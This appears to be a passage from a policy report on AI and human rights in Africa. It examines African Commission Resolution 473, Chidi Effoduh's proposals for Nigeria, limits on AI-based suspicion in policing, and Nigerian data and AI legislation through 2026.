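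Only the seventh paragraph commits the Commission itself to anything. The second and third describe the Kenyan herders' troubles almost exactly, since their software assessed local cows by a foreign template and gave no reasons they could check. But both paragraphs address states, and the resolution does not specify how a government should enforce them against a private app. The third is also very demanding, because even the engineers who build a large neural network cannot easily understand its inner workings. A state that took the paragraph literally would have to forbid many systems or settle for a simplified explanation. Effoduh's idea of training midwives and other local people to explain AI decisions takes the second approach.

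The Commission wants both law and ethics to guide AI governance. The fourth paragraph of Resolution 473 uses the phrase "legal and ethical", which counts against any sharp opposition between the two, and the preamble mentions Ubuntu and a "communitarian ethos" as values that should shape global AI governance. The resolution supports Effoduh's view that AI policy should comply with human-rights obligations, but it gives no reason to think ethical principles are a poor substitute for those obligations.

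### Meaningful human control

The sixth paragraph of Resolution 473 extends a rule about weapons to every AI system with far-reaching consequences for people. The rule comes from a 2015 general comment on the right to life, in which the Commission wrote that "any machine autonomy in the selection of human targets" or in the use of force should be subject to meaningful human control. According to the study, this made the Commission the first regional intergovernmental human-rights institution to endorse the idea. By asking for the norm to be codified, the Commission concedes that it is not yet settled law.

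There are two arguments for human control over weapons. The first, made in the study, is that police may kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and that judging necessity and proportionality takes human understanding of the situation. This argument would weaken if machines became better at such judgements than frightened police officers. The second comes from a 2018 statement, which the African Commission quotes in the resolution, where the African Group of states called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" for people to give up control to machines. On that view, even a perfectly accurate weapon would be wrong, because a machine should not decide that a person dies.

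The second argument is difficult to extend to civilian life, since few people would find it repugnant for a program to sort tax returns. The limit to "far reaching consequences" excludes such cases, but the Commission does not say which consequences count as far reaching. Those of bail, asylum and welfare decisions presumably do.

The resolution also does not define "meaningful". An official who approves a program's recommendation every few seconds has formal control over each decision but almost no influence on it. A useful definition would require officials to have enough time and information to disagree with the program, and the authority to overrule it.

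### Effoduh's reading of the resolution

Effoduh summarised Resolution 473 in the November 2021 brief on Nigeria, nine months after the Commission adopted it. He covers African values, compatibility with human rights and the adaptation of imported technology, and calls these "steps in the right direction". He leaves out meaningful human control and understandable decisions. The second omission is more surprising, because explainability is one of the standards the brief proposes for Nigeria's AI policy.

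Effoduh's summary makes the resolution look a little more like law than it is. In the resolution, fairness, transparency and similar values are "underlying principles" that guide the use of AI, but Effoduh presents them as African "human rights norms and standards". Some, such as dignity and non-discrimination, are rights in the Charter, but the Charter contains no general right to diversity or transparency. Effoduh also writes that the Commission "resolved" that imported technologies should suit Africa, but the Commission only urged governments to ensure this.

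The omission of human control does not show that Effoduh rejects it. The brief discusses national security but not autonomous weapons, and it proposes a similar rule for policing, that AI assessments should not by themselves justify reasonable suspicion because they only estimate probabilities. A police officer would then remain responsible for deciding whether to treat someone as a suspect. This rule is narrower than the Commission's principle, which covers any system with serious consequences, and it does not specify whether the officer must be able to reject the AI's assessment in practice.

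### The Commission's study and its critics

The Commission promised the study in 2021, and the present draft took more than four years to reach public comment. Earlier versions went to workshops in Nairobi and Kigali in 2024. The drafters conclude that existing human-rights law applies to AI and should be the foundation for governing it, but is not enough. They find few dedicated AI laws in Africa, scattered data protection rules, and new problems such as autonomous systems and algorithms that make decisions once left to people.

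They also come closer than the resolution to Effoduh's position. They argue that the risks of AI require binding rules as a foundation for any ethical guidelines, and that a human-rights approach should take precedence over others. Ethics would still fill gaps in the law, help identify harms that need regulating and set standards above the legal minimum.

Their main proposal is an African Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out broad principles and leaves the details to later agreements, as the UN climate convention left them to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Before the convention, the Commission would issue two declarations, one on civilian and one on military AI, and then a model law that national parliaments could adapt. The drafters also want a special rapporteur on AI, an expert who would investigate violations and deal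 with governments.

ICNL and its partners object that the findings do not support these recommendations. The drafters present the Council of Europe's AI convention as a model without assessing it. They call existing African law inadequate without examining closely how it already deals with AI, where it fails, or whether amending it or enforcing it better would work as well as a new treaty. The critics also want more African examples in the chapter on civil and political rights, and recommendations that the Commission could carry out itself. The Commission has no power to adopt a treaty on behalf of African states.

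The criticism is largely fair. The section on whether existing law is adequate is about a page long and treats algorithmic decision-making as a gap, but data protection statutes in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa already restrict decisions based solely on automated processing. For Nigeria, the drafters cite the 2019 data protection regulation but overlook the 2023 act, which includes a right to contest such decisions. These statutes do not cover weapons or every use of AI. They may also be badly enforced, but a new convention would not fix that. It could also take a long time. African Union states adopted the data protection convention in 2014, and it took nine years for enough of them to ratify it to bring it into force.

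Effoduh's influence on the study is hard to detect. The main text and footnotes don't cite Effoduh, although the drafters share the concern about imported systems and data colonialism. The contents page lists a bibliography and a literature review that are missing from the circulated version, so a citation may appear in one of those. The circulated version is unfinished in other ways too. The drafters describe the Council of Europe as still developing its convention, then call the same convention "recently adopted" a few pages later.

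## What states and companies would have to do

An African convention on AI is years away at best, so for now most of the duties in Effoduh's framework would have to come from national law and policy. The fullest list is in the 2021 brief, where the second to sixth of seven recommendations contain the legal duties. The first recommendation is a survey of Nigeria's needs and weaknesses, such as its lack of data centres, and the last is a large training programme, with possible incentives for firms that don't automate jobs completely.

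### Standards, data and procurement

Effoduh wants Nigeria's AI policy to align with UN and regional standards, chiefly Resolution 473 and the UN human rights office's call for a moratorium on high-risk systems such as live facial recognition in public spaces. Effoduh cites this call approvingly but does not say whether Nigeria should adopt a moratorium. This is a significant gap because robots in Nigeria's airports already identify passengers.

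In 2021 Nigeria had a data protection regulation and some guidelines for public bodies, but no statute. Effoduh called these rules commendable but insufficient and asked for a comprehensive law with special protection for children's data. He also wanted an independent data ombudsman, because the government is the country's largest data processor.

A serious objection to the whole framework is that it relies on states to protect people's rights, when states are often the ones violating them. An ombudsman is a partial answer, since the same government usually appoints the ombudsman and pays the staff. The ombudsman's effectiveness would depend heavily on details that Effoduh leaves out, such as a protected budget and the power to inspect police databases.

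According to the brief, more than 90 per cent of the software used in Nigeria is imported. Effoduh recommends that public buyers describe the problem they want to solve instead of specifying a product, define the public benefit and weigh the risks. He also recommends that they require open licences and compatible systems, so that a ministry can change supplier later. He would give priority to local systems, especially for public purposes. This preference is industrial policy more than human-rights policy, because a face-recognition system built in Lagos invades privacy as much as an imported one, although a Nigerian court can more easily exercise jurisdiction over its maker.

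The procurement recommendation ends with the most demanding duty in the brief, a human rights impact assessment of "every AI system" before Nigeria adopts it. Effoduh covers this duty in one sentence and does not explain who would carry out the assessment, whether it would be published, or what findings would prevent a purchase. The requirement is also too broad, since it would include the spam filter on a ministry's email. A workable version would screen all systems briefly and fully assess those that could deprive someone of liberty, income or medical care.

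### Why a prediction is not enough for an arrest

Effoduh asks for the tightest limits in law enforcement, criminal justice, immigration and national security, where agencies should have to justify using AI at all. The main rule is that AI assessments "by themselves should not be a basis for reasonable suspicion", because Effoduh regards their predictions as merely probabilistic. Section 35 of Nigeria's constitution allows arrest on reasonable suspicion of an offence, among other grounds.

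Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose software screens a million air passengers, ten of whom are planning an attack. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. That sounds accurate, but it flags about 10,000 innocent people along with the nine attackers, so the chance that a flagged passenger is an attacker is

$$\frac{9}{9 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.0009,$$

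or less than one in a thousand. Nobody would call that reasonable suspicion.

However, the result depends on how rare the crime is. If one in five tax returns of a certain type were fraudulent, 96 per cent of those flagged by software with the same error rates would be fraudulent. Eyewitnesses are often wrong too, and reasonable suspicion is itself a judgement of probability, well short of proof. So the rule can't be justified solely by the fact that predictions are probabilistic.

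Police officers must give a court grounds it can test, and a lawyer cannot test a software score if the vendor keeps the formula secret. Many profiles also rely on what other people have done. A man's religion and travel history may place him in a group with a slightly higher rate of some crime, but that is not evidence that he did anything. The police records behind the forecast may also be biased. Officers record more crime where they patrol more, so the software sends them back to the same streets, and the new arrests seem to confirm its forecast.

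Effoduh argues that flagging people as likely terrorists can undermine the presumption of innocence. But section 36(5) of the constitution gives that presumption to people charged with an offence, and a flagged traveller has not been charged. In practice, though, the traveller has to persuade officials that she is harmless, often without knowing why they suspect her. Section 42, on discrimination, is a firmer basis for a complaint if the software used her religion or ethnic group. The government could reply that section 35 allows detention where it is reasonably necessary to prevent a crime.

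The words "by themselves" leave a loophole, since an officer could add that the suspect looked nervous and claim to have complied. A stricter rule would require grounds for arrest that the officer could defend without mentioning the score. Police could still use software to decide where to look.

### How the duties reach companies

The brief's fifth recommendation is to reinforce the state's responsibility to protect human rights and businesses' responsibility to respect them. This is the language of the UN Guiding Principles, which Effoduh names only in a footnote. He cites no case, but the obvious African precedent for the state's duty is the Ogoni decision, *SERAC v Nigeria*. SERAC, the Social and Economic Rights Action Centre, was one of the two complainants.

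In that decision the African Commission held that states must respect, protect, promote and fulfil the rights in the Charter. To protect a right, a state must pass and enforce laws against violations by private parties. Nigeria was responsible because it had let the oil companies operate without restraint. By the same reasoning, a government that knows security firms are using discriminatory software and does nothing could itself be violating the Charter.

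The Commission also asked Nigeria to ensure that social and environmental impact assessments were done before future oil development, to inform communities about the risks, and to give them meaningful access to regulators. These requests closely match the prior assessment, explanation and chance to object that Effoduh wants for AI. But the Commission derived the assessments from the Charter's rights to health and a satisfactory environment, which most software doesn't threaten, so a lawyer applying the decision to AI would have to argue by analogy.

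*SERAC* also shows how badly a state can itself violate human rights. Nigerian soldiers had attacked Ogoni villages, and the state oil company was the majority partner in the consortium that polluted them.

Companies have a separate responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles. A company should adopt a human-rights policy, investigate what harm its business may cause, act on the findings, check whether the action worked, and report publicly. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should help remedy the harm. The responsibility also covers harm that customers cause with its products. For example, if Nigerian police use a foreign developer's software to profile a religious minority, the developer should press the police to stop and consider ending the contract if they refuse.

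None of this is binding on the developer, but a government could make some of it binding through procurement. The Guiding Principles encourage states to promote respect for human rights among the firms they buy from, and a ministry could require impact assessments and audits in its contracts. It could then sue or dismiss a supplier that ignored those requirements. The people harmed usually could not enforce the contract, because they are not parties to it, unless the government also gave them a right to complain.

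### From Nigeria to the continent, and to richer states

In 2024 Effoduh and colleagues extended the programme to all of Africa and reduced it to five proposals: assess national priorities, govern data around people's needs, align policy with human-rights standards, be critical of AI in sensitive public sectors, and insist on representative data and transparent procurement. They kept the rule about reasonable suspicion but softened a more general one. Effoduh had written in the brief's key points that AI assessments alone should not be a basis for decisions. In the 2024 version, such assessments "should perhaps not be a basis for sensitive human decisions". The softer wording would still cover decisions about visas and school places as well as arrests.

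The additions include the data trust, an independent body with a legal duty to manage data for the benefit of a wider group. It might settle who speaks for a district's cattle herders when a company wants their photographs, provided the herders could choose and remove the trustees. Effoduh and colleagues also want systems intended for Africans to learn from African data, but they warn that collecting more of it without benefiting Africans could become "data colonialism".

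The 2024 article drops two of the brief's most useful items, the human rights impact assessment of every system and the Guiding Principles. Its nearest equivalent is a passage in which the Africa–Canada consortium encourages privacy assessments as part of ethical assessments. This is a step backwards for a framework that is supposed to rest on rights.

Another large objection, which Effoduh and colleagues raise themselves, is that many African states have tight budgets and too few staff for data governance, and their regulators lack the tools to keep up with technology. The researchers propose that governments prioritize data governance and invest in regulators, which mostly restates the problem. A poor country could instead make vendors pay for assessments and have its regulator check a sample. Under Nigeria's 2019 data regulation, licensed private firms similarly audited companies' compliance.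 The weakness of this approach is that auditors have little incentive to criticize the companies that pay them.

Richer countries are another possible source of money. In their article on legal infrastructure, Effoduh, Kingsley Eze and Victor Ufot base these countries' duty to help on two provisions of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Article 2(1) commits each state to take steps, alone and through international assistance, towards fully realising the covenant's rights. Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress.

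The article turns this duty into four tests for AI policy. The table matches each test with facts or examples from its footnotes, but the matches are this report's reconstruction.

| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit allocation | Who gains? | A foreign firm's free diagnosis app collects medical images, and the firm sells the resulting product worldwide without sharing the profits |
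| Cost-bearance | Who pays, including in water and power? | Data centres may be straining scarce groundwater in Lagos |
| Voice in standards | Who helps to write the technical rules? | African proposals to keep user data in the country met lobbying from large technology companies |
| Capacity building | Who gains skills and computing power? | Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people and under 1 per cent of data-centre capacity |

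Effoduh and colleagues propose policies such as placing data centres near renewable power, combining public and private finance, and using models whose weights anyone can download. The tests are good questions to ask of any AI project. The legal duty behind them is more doubtful, because Article 2(1) of the covenant does not say how much help a state owes or to whom. When states negotiated a complaints procedure for the covenant in the 2000s, Canada and the United Kingdom were among those that called such help a moral duty, not a legal one. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has never ratified the covenant.

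More capacity could also make abuses easier, since a government could satisfy all four tests and still use its new computers to track the opposition. Effoduh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that African governments have bought facial recognition and other surveillance systems without clear legal limits, and that people in poorer countries often have weaker courts to turn to.

### What the fieldwork adds about explanation

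Effoduh has the most first-hand evidence for the duty to explain. Besides the case of the misread Kenyan cattle, the twenty months of fieldwork included a more hopeful case in Tanzania, where a women's health organisation was using an early version of an AI ultrasound tool. Staff swept a small probe across a woman's abdomen, and the software turned the scan into measurements and pictures on a tablet. According to Effoduh, the women were thrilled to see simulations of their babies. But the software sometimes flagged a possible problem without giving a reason, or changed its assessment from one scan to the next, and some women became worried or stopped trusting it.

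The organisation's midwives and health specialists asked the mostly foreign developers for training. Some staff then explained the results to patients in Swahili, described possible errors, and told women when they needed a follow-up. Effoduh compares these staff to griots, the West African storytellers and musicians who interpret a community's history for its members.

A vignette like this can prove that something is possible. Midwives learned to explain a system they had not built, and a template of Western cattle misled Kenyan herders. Vignettes can also reveal a cause that a survey might miss, such as the herders having no way to tell the developers about their breeds. They are much weaker evidence of what is typical or what works. Effoduh does not describe how he selected the 255 interviewees, and he does not compare women who had an explainer with women who did not.

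Greater trust does not mean that the scans were right. A kind and fluent midwife could persuade patients to trust a faulty machine, so the people who explain it need to know its error rates as well as how it works. They also need time, which midwives in busy clinics rarely have.

### A worked example: the chama

A chama is an informal savings and lending group, common in Kenya, whose members regularly pay into a shared fund. Effoduh found no credit-assessment tool in sub-Saharan Africa that could explain how it accounted for the creditworthiness people show by taking part in a chama. That observation is his, but the case below is invented. The analysis applies his framework using Kenyan law that he does not discuss.

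A market trader in Kisumu has paid 2,000 shillings a month into a chama for six years and has repaid every loan she took from it. She applies for a loan through a phone app that scores her on her mobile-money history. Her contributions go to the treasurer's phone, so the app counts them as spending and rejects her application within seconds.

No treaty gives the trader a right to a loan. Her best claim is to equality, which the African Charter and Article 27 of Kenya's constitution protect. Article 27 forbids indirect discrimination by private parties as well as the state. Kenyan women rely more than men on savings groups, known as chamas, so software that ignores chamas may put women at a disadvantage even if it has no data on anyone's sex. To prove this, the trader would need figures that the lender holds.

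Kenya licenses digital lenders and must protect the borrower from discrimination. The constitution and Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 bind the lender. If a foreign company built the software, that company has a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, even where Kenyan law doesn't apply to it.

In its assessment before launch, the lender should ask chama members how they save, and compare refusals and repayments for women and men and for members and non-members. Chama contributions may not predict whether someone will repay an app, because people may repay a chama out of concern that their friends would know if they didn't. In that case, the lender has a fair reason to ignore contributions. But if they do predict repayment, the lender has been turning away good customers. Using a chama's accounts would also expose other members'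 finances, so those members would have to agree.

Effoduh thinks such tools should state from the start which financial culture they come from. The trader should therefore learn, in a language she speaks well, that the app assumes people save through banks and mobile money and that it treated her contributions as spending. She should also learn what evidence could change the result. A local agent could explain this in person, as the Tanzanian midwives did.

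Under section 35 of the Kenyan act, she can ask the lender to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not based solely on automated processing. She could also complain to the data protection commissioner or go to court. The proper remedy is a new decision in which the lender takes her savings record seriously, though it might still refuse her. A new decision in her case would not change the software for everyone else, so the regulator would also have to make the lender correct it. If Kenya's institutions failed her, she could complain to the African Commission, but only against Kenya.

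### What Nigeria has done since 2021

Nigeria now has several of the things Effoduh's brief asked for, though not necessarily because of it. The brief supported a data protection bill that was already before parliament.

| Request in the 2021 brief | Position in Nigeria by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive data protection law | The Data Protection Act of 2023 |
| Independent ombudsman | The Nigeria Data Protection Commission, independent on paper, whose head the president appoints |
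| Human rights impact assessment of every system | The 2023 act requires a narrower privacy assessment for high-risk processing |
| Limits on AI in policing and security | No AI statute, and the 2023 act exempts much of this work from its duties |
| Rights-respecting AI policy | A national AI strategy published in 2024, and several bills |

The exemption for police investigating crime and agencies protecting national security matters most, because it frees them from many of the act's obligations, including the privacy assessment, in the fields where Effoduh wanted the strictest limits. In allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), the commentator Godwin Agaba Ochube argues that the act covers what happens to data and not what AI systems do with it. This is slightly overstated, since section 37 lets people contest significant decisions that are solely automated. But an organisation may be able to avoid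 section 37 by having an employee approve each result.

The government's role as a data processor has also grown. Eleanya (2026) reports in *New NIMC law turns identity into critical digital infrastructure* that a new law makes the national identity agency responsible for digital identity and other public digital infrastructure. In 2024, Paradigm Initiative, which published Effoduh's brief, found a website selling Nigerians' identity numbers for 100 naira each. The agency denied that anyone had breached its database.

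AI legislation has moved slowly. Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* lists several bills since 2021, the first of which lapsed. The 2024 strategy proposes national AI principles, a regulator and a framework for managing risk. The most advanced bill, on the digital economy and e-governance, would require AI systems to be fair, transparent, non-discriminatory and subject to human oversight. The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) could audit systems, suspend dangerous ones, and fine firms up to 10 million naira (about $7,300) or 2 per cent of their annual Nigerian revenue. When setting detailed rules, it would consider whether a system's effects on people's rights can be reversed. This comes closer to Effoduh's programme than anything in the 2023 act.

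The Senate gave the bill a second reading in July 2025, according to News Express' *Senate moves to legalise AI, E-Governance* (2025). That November, the National Assembly Library Trust Fund's *Digital Economy Bill Poised for Presidential Assent* (2025) reported that the bill would go to the president within the week. But it was still at third reading in July 2026, according to ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026), and the chairman of the responsible Senate committee again promised a law within weeks.

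A separate bill on digital sovereignty would require foreign companies that train AI on Nigerian data to pay 2 per cent of their Nigerian revenue into a national AI fund and do at least 30 per cent of the related research in Nigeria. These provisions would score well on benefit allocation and capacity building, but Adaramola describes no payment to the people whose data the companies use. The bill would also require foreign companies to store Nigerians' data in the country, where the security services could reach it more easily.

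The e-governance bill has its own independence problem. NITDA also runs the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, which is meant to speed up AI development. allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the government launched GovGuide Nigeria, a voice and text assistant for public services that Publica AI built with the communications ministry, Meta and the centre. If GovGuide went badly wrong, NITDA would have to decide whether to suspend a system its own centre had helped build.
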